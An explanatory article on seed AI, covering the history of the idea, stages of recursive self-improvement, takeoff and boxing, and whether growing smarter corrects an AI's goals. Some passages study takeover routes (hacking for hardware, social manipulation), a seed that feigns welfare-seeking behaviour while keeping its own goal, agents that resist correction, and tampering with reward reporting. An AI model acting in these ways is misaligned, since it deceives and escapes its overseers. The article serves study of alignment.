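# Seed AI: the self-improving system that is not yet superintelligent

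## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that is not yet superintelligent but can improve its own design, or build its successor, well enough to lead to superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A seed AI may be mediocre in most of those fields, as long as it is good at making AI, which means writing programs, testing designs and judging which designs are better. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each better version is also better at making the next, and an intelligence explosion when each round comes faster than the last.

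The idea matters to those who study AI risk because people choose a seed AI's goals while its abilities are still modest, but a much more capable system may be pursuing those goals later, when nobody can change them.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most accounts begin with the British statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell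 them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition, though Gizmodo's account of the paper includes it.

Good's 1965 argument is short because its premise is so strong. It assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, which includes designing machines. It leaves open how anyone would build such a machine, and what would happen with one that could design AI well but do little else. A seed AI belongs to the stage before Good's machine exists.

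Good had come closer to this idea in earlier work. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) required only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach a "baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

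Others had parts of the same idea. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to program a child's mind and then educate it. Turing's child machine starts small and learns, but people remain its designers. The survey also quotes John von Neumann on machines that build other machines. He held that below a critical level of complexity, each machine builds something simpler than itself, and that above this level the process can become explosive. Most later arguments about seed AI concern whether such a threshold exists for software and how high it is.

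### The coining of the term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), introduced the term "seed AI" in September 1998, in an argument about how AI would get from human level to superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of a "singularity", a break in human history that smarter-than-human minds would bring about. Thirteen did, and *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects their comments. Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. One commentator, the philosopher Max More, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to anything drastically more intelligent.

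Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. His reply used three quantities: a program's computing power, its efficiency in turning that power into intelligence, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent program can better optimise its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent on the same hardware. Yudkowsky granted that this loop might stall at the human level, since nearly all humans have about the same intelligence, which could indicate a general bottleneck. He guessed that it would stall somewhat earlier, when the program had to understand its own architecture, and that the program would then jump sharply past human ability.

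The size of the jump would depend on how inefficient the seed was. Suppose a seed needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it matches the brain's efficiency, it can run its old intelligence on one hundredth of its hardware and use the rest to become smarter. A seed that was already about as efficient as its programmers could make it would have no such spare capacity and might stay at human level for years, with ten as Yudkowsky's upper limit. These were guesses, not measurements, but they show that even Yudkowsky, who coined the term, did not take continuous acceleration for granted.

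The notes for that reply became a separate document. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced it the same evening, 7 September, and listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. The two messages of September 1998 contain the earliest known uses of the term. Twenty months later, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, presented the better-known version 2.0a as a guide to building "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". In November 1999, Yudkowsky said he had coined the term. When a correspondent recalled a philosophy list using the phrase for artificial life, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, answered that others might have reinvented it with another meaning.

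The definition changed in these years. *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) required that the program understand its own source code and be able to rewrite both the code and the architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, which would let it build new hardware. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) added that a seed AI is "initially dumber than human", which separates it from Good's machine. A longer work, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), then set out the theory behind the term. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study on giving such a system goals that are good for people, cites that work in defining a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

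There is less agreement on how general the seed must be. LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, defines a seed AI as an artificial *general* intelligence, though one that may start with minimal intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI*, by contrast, Yudkowsky advised designers to assume, as a safety margin rather than a forecast, that a self-modifying system could begin open-ended self-improvement without general intelligence.

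### Four things that are easy to confuse

Plenty of ordinary software improves itself and then stops. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs faster, and programmers can also run it on its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20 percent faster and the second another 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The compiler finds the same improvements more quickly but doesn't become able to find new ones. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at improving itself, so buying more memory does not count, though inventing a better kind of memory might.

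Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, is harder to classify. Its method resembled a seed AI's, since some of its rules of thumb could revise others, and it produced results that people had not found, in areas from game-playing to chip design. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. But like the compiler, it did not keep improving itself. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) attributed this to a limitation Lenat acknowledged, which was that Eurisko could not program itself for new domains. When it had exhausted the areas people had set up for it, a person had to supply another.

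A true seed AI would keep improving itself. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, but a hypothetical one could redesign its own learning method, check that the new method is better, and use it to find a further redesign that the old method would have missed. The same program might still be very bad at law or conversation.

Human-level AI is defined by the breadth of what it can do, while a seed AI is defined by its ability to improve itself, whatever its starting level, so a system can be either one without being the other. A system equal to an average adult in every respect would be human-level but not a seed AI, because the average adult cannot do AI research. Yudkowsky gives the example of a human-equivalent AI that runs a city's traffic, which could do that job for decades without changing its own design. At the highest level of ability, he describes a superintelligence that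 acts as an operating system for all the matter in a solar system. A seed AI is a possible route from the lower levels to that one.

### Goals, takeoff and boxing

A *final goal*, which Yudkowsky called a "supergoal", is something a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. Someone might open a car door to get into the car, and get into the car to drive to work, but will do neither if the train turns out to be quicker. The means can change with the system's beliefs without the final goal changing. A mind that wants a wet sponge will put the sponge in water, but if it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. Learning more about fire and water corrects this mistake without giving the mind a reason to stop wanting a wet sponge.

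A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, so that a system can rank outcomes and choose the best. *Creating Friendly AI* calls this number "desirability" and gives a small worked example. A mind scores the result of taking some action at 23.75 and of not taking it at 8.94, so taking the action is worth the difference, 14.81. A preparatory step with an 83 percent chance of leading to the action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the score for the action falls to 19, the step's value falls to about 8.35, because the step has no value of its own. A mistake in the numbers at the top is therefore much more serious than one lower down, because it affects every plan. Real systems need not contain an explicit utility function, and it is disputed whether trained ones behave as though they did.

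*Takeoff* is the period in which a system, or AI as a whole, goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In 2001, Yudkowsky contrasted the assumption of a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, with that of a "hard" takeoff, lasting weeks or hours. A faster takeoff leaves people less time to notice a problem. In a hard takeoff, AIs of about human ability would exist very briefly or not at all, so nobody could study one at length before a more capable system followed.

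*Boxing* means confining an AI by limiting its channels to the outside world, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection and letting it communicate only through text. Yudkowsky advised designers not to rely on boxing, and to assume that no one could forcibly constrain the system.

### From hand-written code to trained networks

The seed AI proposed in 1999 was a program that people would write line by line. *The Plan to Singularity* called for a huge amount of original coding and proposed dividing the work among volunteers, as the makers of the Linux operating system had done. Yudkowsky argued that a human programmer is like a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for code. An AI built with that missing sense, he argued, would have an advantage in working with code, including its own.

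By 2026 the candidate is instead a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit its training data or earn reward. Engineers write this procedure but not the weights, which researchers can interpret only in part. Good came closer to predicting this than Yudkowsky did. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in 1962 he had already suggested training brain-like networks by reinforcement. Such a system would improve on itself much as its makers do, with one or many copies writing the training code, preparing data, running experiments on small models and then training a successor. AI companies already hand their models much of this work, though people still set the direction and supply the computers.

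Three parts of the old definition still apply: the seed starts below superintelligence, its skill at building AI drives the improvement, and each generation must be better than the last at producing the next. The requirement that it understand its own code applies less well, because a network can write excellent training software without being able to read its own weights. No one has to design it as a seed either, since a commercial coding assistant could become one by getting good enough at its job. A program can rewrite a file in seconds, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a takeoff within hours is harder to picture, at least at the start.

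The word "self" is also problematic. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that a program that replaces most of its code is really building a different system to pursue the same goals. With trained networks, the successor is literally a different system, and whether it keeps the same goals depends on its training. His survey also distinguished direct self-improvement from an indirect kind, in which human scientists and AI programs work together. He argued that the indirect kind is not properly self-improvement, because the scientists themselves do not improve. Much of the work inside AI companies in 2026 is of this indirect kind, and it gets closer to the older idea of self-improving AI only as humans do a smaller share of it.

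### What people disagree about

The oldest dispute about seed AI is whether it could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange on this question. The underlying disagreement is whether each gain in skill at AI research makes the next one easier or whether each gain takes more effort than the last. People also disagree about whether skill at AI research is enough to make a system powerful, or whether it would first need broad knowledge of the world.

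Another disagreement concerns *moral ignorance*, which covers both not knowing what people value and not being moved by it. A system that grows more intelligent should overcome the first. It is much less clear whether it would overcome the second, or whether its successors would inherit good values if it had them. Some critics reject the idea of a single seed and expect improvement to come from many systems, firms and researchers at once, with none far ahead. For those who do take the seed seriously, the practical question is at what level of ability confinement or an agreed stopping point would still work, and whether anyone would recognise that level before passing it.

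## The view that a competent programmer is enough

On one view, a system that is very good at improving AI needs no other strong skill to become superintelligent. It can later build other skills, such as strategy or persuasion, into itself or its successors. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest early statement of this view. Most of the paper is a theory of how general intelligence works. In the third part, Yudkowsky supposes that somebody has built a modest general intelligence and asks what would follow if it could work on its own code.

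### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the material improves while the improver stays the same. Human culture is the main example. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge accumulates faster and faster, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. The evolution of humanity's ancestors is another example. Language and larger brains made further adaptations possible, but natural selection itself did not improve.

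Strong self-improvement raises the intelligence that does the improving. A seed AI that finds a better way to reason will reason better when it looks for the next improvement. Yudkowsky cautiously concluded from this that the history of culture is a poor guide to what a seed AI would do. Culture had a powerful improver from the start, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak one. Its progress could therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

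In a mailing-list exchange in February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a brain that learns better ways of learning while its basic machinery stays fixed, one that can add new neurotransmitters, and one that can rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky counted only the first as weak self-improvement. By that standard, a language model that keeps notes on what has worked is improving itself weakly, while one that helps to train a successor is taking part in strong self-improvement if the successor is better at that same job.

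The loop would start small. If an AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory, the routine becomes partly the AI's own work, so when something else makes the AI more intelligent, it may be able to improve the routine again. Yudkowsky calls this "self-encapsulation". The second gain may not be large enough to produce a third, and as long as the AI has rewritten only a few small components, such gains will be minor compared with what the programmers contribute. Improvements can also happen at different levels. Ordinary learning adds to a system's expertise, but it takes a more advanced system to improve its own mental talents, and a still more advanced one to improve the computing processes underneath them.

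Some critics object that the idea of an intelligence improving itself is circular. Yudkowsky answers that high-level reasoning is very different from the simple processes it rests on, and that a mind can work on those processes one at a time without having to improve "intelligence" as a whole.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, raised a different doubt in 2006, when he told Yudkowsky that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Baum suggested that the top level of a mind may be a simple, fixed module that compares options and picks the best, while all the progress comes from better modules below it. He added that culture has changed thinking itself, through inventions such as the axiomatic method. Yudkowsky replied that it makes no difference which layer the progress comes from, and invited Baum to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 megahertz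 instead of 200 hertz. His point was that a mind can gain more if it can change its own workings at a deeper level.

Baum's examples suggest that the distinction is a matter of degree, since people who have writing and algebra are better at improving things than people who don't. But neither invention gave anyone a faster or larger brain. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a machine could change things about itself that people cannot change about themselves, but it doesn't show that the machine would know which changes to make.

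### The stages of self-improvement

Yudkowsky describes the approach to strong self-improvement as several parallel series of stages, which he calls epochs. He keeps them apart because a system might be well advanced in one and not in another. Three of the series have four stages each:

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the underlying method, as an optimising compiler does | Applies a few fixed routines everywhere, and then has nothing left to do | Helps programmers no more than an ordinary compiler would |
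| 2 | Changes the method in line with simple ideas about what the code is for | Searches for improvements, but each further gain costs far more computing than the last | Improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project noticeably |
| 3 | Connects measures of usefulness to particular methods, and so can invent and test new ones | Always has many improvements in view, mostly minor; only the programmers' work reveals new kinds | Does a significant part of the work, while nearly all progress depends on the programmers' creativity |
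| 4 | Connects an idea of intelligence to its own thinking and code, and so can add a new process that contributes to intelligence | Sometimes becomes smart enough, through its own changes, to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

An AI at the fourth stage of understanding can invent new methods, but its ideas may still be worse than the programmers'. Whether the AI or the programmers contribute more to a given problem depends on how skilled each is and how much effort each puts into it.

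Another series covers overall intelligence. It runs from tools whose behaviour programmers specify directly, through "prehuman" systems with some mind-like behaviour, to "infrahuman" systems, which broadly resemble human minds and may excel in a few fields but are much weaker overall.

All of these lists stop below human level. Yudkowsky explains that AI researchers of the time treated anything further as taboo because earlier claims of human equivalence had fallen far short. He adds the missing stages, in which the AI contributes as much as the programmers, then more, and at some point reaches open-ended self-improvement, where progress could continue without programmers.

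The taboo has since gone. In May 2026, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said that people might soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. AI companies whose models do much of the coding while people still set the direction seem to be around the third or fourth stage in the last column.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used more loosely now. Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only once a system had general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it, so people who agree that it has begun may mean very different things.

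### Why programming skill might come first

The argument that a machine's programming ability could exceed its other abilities begins with the claim that people are naturally bad at programming. Human ancestors needed vision and social skills, but they never had to read code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) gives the example of a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader goes line by line, recalls what each line should do, and works out what the whole program does from that. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track and starts thinking about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself.

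A machine might have a "codic modality", a sense for code equivalent to the visual cortex that the "blind painter" lacks. It would take in as much code at once as its working memory could hold, and notice features in it as people notice edges and shapes. A small feature might be a line that uses a pointer (the address of some data) without checking that the address holds anything. A larger one might be how cleanly the program divides into parts. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to give the system a rough picture of what the line does. *Sensory modality for code*, a LessWrong discussion, compares this to a vision system that reduces a video feed to the positions of the objects in it and discards most of the information.

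Such a sense would perceive code but not write it. Yudkowsky insisted that it would be helpless without a larger mind to form concepts about what it perceived.

Computers also do repetitive work without getting bored, and they execute billions of steps a second, while human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky argued that a person may still beat an optimising compiler on a short stretch of time-critical machine code, but compilers now produce most machine code because they can put far more effort into it in the same time. A more advanced system might bring the same effort to higher levels of design. If it also had a sense for code, he argued, it might surpass people at programming before it equalled them in general intelligence.

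The last step is from programming to everything else. Yudkowsky, citing the AI developer Peter Voss, pictures a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and holds that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion, makes this more exact without assuming that there is any single thing called intelligence. The argument uses two abilities:

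- *G* is an ability that amplifies itself. When a system has more of *G*, its ability to create systems with *G* rises at least in proportion.
- *H* is some other ability that people care about. A large enough increase in *G* can always produce a certain small increase in *H*.

If people can create a system with more *G* than they have, then *G* explodes and *H* explodes with it, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. Chalmers suggests that *G* could be programming ability and *H* some specific kind of reasoning.

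The competent programmer's other abilities could start low, but they would have to rise as its programming improved. Whether they would is a separate question for each ability. Chalmers suggests that scientific ability is more likely to rise with programming ability than happiness is. The link can also be indirect, because *G* need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*. For example, an excellent AI designer that is very bad at negotiating might still build a good negotiator.

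### The objection that programming needs everything else

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post from late 2009, rejects the idea that a specialised organ could make a machine much better at programming than at everything else. It accepts that machines have an advantage in the detailed bookkeeping that fills much of a programmer's day, but finds no reason to expect the same advantage in the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. On this view programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it well only if its makers had solved the problem of AI in general.

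As evidence, the post cites the history of automatic programming, a branch of AI that until the early 1980s tried to produce software from the same specifications a customer would give a human developer. The field disappeared during that decade. A researcher who had worked on one of its last projects blamed the natural-language part, which he thought nobody could build without solving the general problem. The post also points out that people already improve at programming through better languages and new ideas. Its author had seen no argument that rewriting a mind's low-level machinery would work better.

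Later events partly support both sides. Language models now turn English specifications into working programs, and they learned this from code mixed with a vast amount of other text, without anyone designing a separate sense for code. That is closer to what the Foresight Institute post implies. But the models' abilities are very uneven, and programming is among the strongest, as Yudkowsky thought it might be.

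Another of the post's points is harder to answer. Yudkowsky calls it "biological chauvinism" to suppose that an AI equal to a human could never master a programming problem that humans had already solved. The post objects that those humans would be a whole community of specialists, not one average person, and that a system would have to outdo that community to improve itself significantly. A possible reply in Yudkowsky's paper is that AIs could share skills directly and run on much more hardware, so one large mind might do the work of many small ones. He writes that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The comparison helps only if adding hardware makes a larger mind, rather than a faster one or more copies of the same one.

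### The ladder question

Even a system that programs better than its makers could run out of improvements to make. Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement reveals enough new opportunities to make the next one possible. An optimising compiler fails this test. He also compares the process to a row of dominoes. The size of the first improvement matters less than how many others follow from it, which could be none, a few or a whole chain.

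Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect AI to improve well beyond human level. Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight and could keep only changes that were immediately useful, whereas a designer can plan several changes that work only in combination. Humans also seem to be the first species intelligent enough to do science, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were also at the upper limit of intelligence. AI would stay at human level for long only if every route to improvement were blocked at that same level.

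Hardware was one such route. By the figures Yudkowsky used, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold relative to other primates over five million years of human evolution. Computing power was then doubling every 18 months, a rate at which it grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

In their 2006 exchange, Baum argued that crafting intelligent software is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve the problem efficiently in every case. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of *optimal* intelligence. But he said that in NP-hard problems, partial improvements do not add up, because adjusting one part breaks another. Evolution, by contrast, had found one improvement after another in small steps. He thought an AI might eventually meet such a barrier, but only after an enormous leap beyond human intelligence.

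These are good reasons to think that intelligence can exceed the human level and that small steps can raise it, but they are weaker evidence that a system could find the next step by itself. Evolution and culture are both weak self-improvement by Yudkowsky's definition, and he had warned against using them to infer how strong self-improvement would proceed.

Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" would fill the gap. It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, because each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. The size of the returns to AI research is an empirical question.

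### The limits Yudkowsky set

Summaries of seed AI often make it sound easier than Yudkowsky did. LessWrong, for instance, describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and evolve to human level over many rounds of rewriting. Yudkowsky thought the system first had to be a complete, if primitive, mind, and he called building one "a heroic feat in itself". Until then, the system has no general intelligence to use in improving itself. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to ...".

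Early progress would also be slow. A young AI could understand only small parts of itself, and only where programmers had given it a clear measure of success. Its help might still be useful, since people dislike adjusting small details, but the programmers would contribute much more than the AI.

The competent programmer in Yudkowsky's argument is a general mind with one outstanding ability, rather than a narrow tool. He suspected that specialised AI could not match people even within most individual fields, and he treated the chess computer Deep Blue as a special case whose methods would not carry over to anything else.

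He wrote that people had "no idea" where the critical point for open-ended self-improvement lies or how fast progress would be after it. He recommended aiming for general intelligence first but allowed that it might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had managed without it. This possibility disturbed him because he could not think of a way to give such an unthinking process anything like human morality.

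Chalmers likewise accepts that the process could in principle start well below human level, and mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design for a self-improving program that nobody had yet implemented. But he notes that humans are the clearest actual case of a system that might create something more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky later weakened the claim. In 2006, he still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but he no longer said that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process, only that it should be possible to build some kinds of mind that are strongly self-improving. He also no longer called the growth of human culture exponential, but "accelerating", and he doubted that the evolution of human ancestors had accelerated at all.

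### What improving an AI takes besides coding

In 2013, the writer Rob Bensinger wrote that a system need only be able to program good programmers for an intelligence explosion to occur. He mainly wanted to distinguish this skill from an understanding of human values, which a good programmer might lack. But whether that ability is enough depends on how broadly "program" is defined.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a development cycle of formulating research questions, designing experiments, and implementing, testing and refining new systems. Someone also has to supply the data and computers. Of these tasks, only implementation is clearly coding, though much of the testing and refining is close to it.

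Choosing experiments takes judgement about which ideas are worth trying, since a large training run is too expensive to repeat for every idea. A system could write correct code and still lack this judgement, so a seed AI would need to be a competent AI researcher as well as a competent programmer. Still, the knowledge involved is mostly technical. A system could know all it needed about learning methods, statistics and computer hardware while knowing very little about politics or how to comfort someone.

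Judging results is more demanding, and how demanding depends on what the new system is supposed to be better at. A program can check whether another program runs faster or passes a set of tests. A seed AI could make some progress by grading its successors only on such tasks, or only on their skill at AI research, although the value of a research idea may not be clear until after a long experiment. If the successor is meant to be better at medicine, strategy or persuasion, recognising good work in those fields takes knowledge of the world. That knowledge could come from human graders, from what the system already knows, or from acting in the world and observing the results.

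Today's methods provide much of that knowledge anyway, because a network that learns from human writing picks up law, history and ordinary conversation along with code. A modern seed AI is therefore unlikely to be a brilliant programmer that knows nothing else, whether or not AI research requires the rest. Its abilities could still be very uneven, since a system can know about a field without being able to act well in it.

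Computing power is the requirement that depends most on other people. According to Forethought, sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware. A system inside a company needs no special skill to get more hardware, because the company buys the chips and pays for the electricity. Yudkowsky imagined something similar in 2002, when he suggested that a project that achieved an important result might attract funding for a larger cluster, and that its AI might then gain hundreds of times as much computing power.

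A system without a willing owner would have to obtain its own hardware. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. It would use "intelligence amplification" to improve itself. Hacking could get it hardware and money, economic productivity could earn it more money, and social manipulation could win it support. These last three abilities all require some knowledge of how people and institutions behave. A system that is only a competent AI researcher might therefore be able to keep improving itself while people keep supplying the computers. To continue against their wishes, it would first have to acquire the other skills or build a successor that had them.

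## The view that growing smarter does not correct the seed's goals

In his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", Rob Bensinger argues that a seed AI is not likely to pick up good values just because it can build every other skill into itself. The essay opens with someone who summons a superintelligent genie, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger's explanation is that the genie understood what the wisher meant and did not care. A genie too stupid to understand the wish, or too weak to grant it, would not be a superintelligence, and nobody built this one to hate people.

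The wisher assumed that safety was easy because an AI that cannot understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that can understand it only needs to be told. Bensinger replies that this treats the seed and the later superintelligence as one system. The superintelligence would know what people mean, but people have to write the seed first, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. They cannot ask the superintelligence for help because it does not exist yet. Once it does, it already has goals, and those goals determine how it uses its knowledge.

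The programmers' partial understanding therefore keeps shaping the system's behaviour long after the system understands human values better than they did. Bensinger concludes that people could give a well-made AI almost any problem, but would first have to work out for themselves how to make it well.

### Not knowing and not caring

The first kind of moral ignorance is a lack of knowledge. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want as few accidents as possible, and each believes its own side is safer. An AI that ran the traffic and shared their goal could use accident data to find out which side is safer. More intelligence corrects this kind of ignorance, because a system that already wants the right thing has reason to learn how to get it.

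A seed may learn what people value only after it has done irreversible harm. Suppose a system wants people to flourish but does not know how much they love an old city centre, and demolishes it to build better housing. It can learn afterwards that this was a mistake, but it cannot restore the buildings. A seed that starts out ignorant is safe only if it asks or waits before doing anything permanent.

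The second kind of moral ignorance is a lack of concern, which knowledge does not cure. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some critics, among them the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, doubt that a highly intelligent system could still pursue a crude version of what people asked for.

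A system would also have to care about many things. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner tells it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The owner wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would have accepted some harms to others but not all. Each new exception still allows other disasters, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

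The device has no mind, so the story cannot show that an AI would misunderstand the wish. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to correct readers who took it that way. The story is about how much information a goal must contain before a powerful optimiser can safely pursue it. A superintelligence might know all that information without any of it being part of its goal.

### How a system judges a change to its own goals

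A system that can rewrite itself could in principle replace a bad goal with a good one. To decide whether to do so, it has to compare the futures each goal would lead to, and its only standard for comparing them is the goal it already has.

Suppose a seed scores outcomes by how much approval people report, from 0 to 100. It has become clever enough to measure people's welfare too, and it considers rewriting itself to pursue welfare instead. It makes these forecasts:

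| Choice | Reported approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the approval goal | 100 | 10 |
| Switch to the welfare goal | 60 | 90 |

If a seed AI scores its options by its present goal, and keeping that goal scores 100 while switching scores 60, it will keep the goal. It will do so even if it predicts that switching would raise welfare by 80 points, because its scoring gives welfare no weight. A more accurate forecast of welfare would therefore not change its choice.

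A different forecast of approval could change the seed's choice. Suppose there is a probability *p* that people discover what the seed is doing and withdraw all their approval. Keeping the goal then yields an expected 100 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 60 from switching to the welfare goal once *p* exceeds 0.4. Even then, the seed could keep its goal and behave as the welfare-seeking version would, which yields the same 60 and leaves it free to change course later. People could make a real switch worthwhile only if they could inspect the seed's goals as well as its behaviour.

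The same rule protects good goals. A seed that began by pursuing welfare would compare 90 with 10 and refuse to become an approval-seeker.

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems would generally try to preserve their goals for this reason. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some designs. Their agents receive a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and multiply the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. At any step, an agent can also replace its own utility function. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in whether they foresee that a changed self would act differently:

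| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have at the time | Its present or its changed self | Wants to make its goal trivially easy |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | Is indifferent to changing itself, so may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed self | Makes only harmless changes, and resists correction |

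One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets a single command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, its total is 6. After the change, the AI would play carelessly and might earn only 0.1 per step by the original utility function, for a total of 1. A hedonistic agent would enter the command because it compares 10 with 6, while a realistic agent would not, because it compares 1 with 6.

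Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assuming that an agent changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and showed that *every* optimal realistic agent keeps acting well according to its original utility function. Their theorem does not cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone but might still alter the program that reports who won.

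Whether a system preserves its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates the future, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will. The hedonistic agent fails to preserve its goal, but it does not end up with a better one. It stops pursuing chess and then pursues nothing, or only its own survival so that it can keep its perfect score. The realistic agent is more useful, but a seed built this way is also more worrying if its goal is mistaken, because it will resist its designers' attempts to correct the goal.

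### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, the theoretical design that Chalmers mentioned, is the strictest version of a system that judges changes by its present goals. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for mathematical proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function.

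The searcher generates possible rewrites along with possible proofs, and looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

utility if the machine makes this rewrite now > utility if it carries on as it is

When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. "Carrying on" includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now is worth more than waiting for another. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that would block a larger one later.

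The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. An approval-seeking Gödel machine in the example above could never prove this about the welfare goal, since switching would lower its approval by 40 points. It might prove many theorems about human welfare and use them to win more approval.

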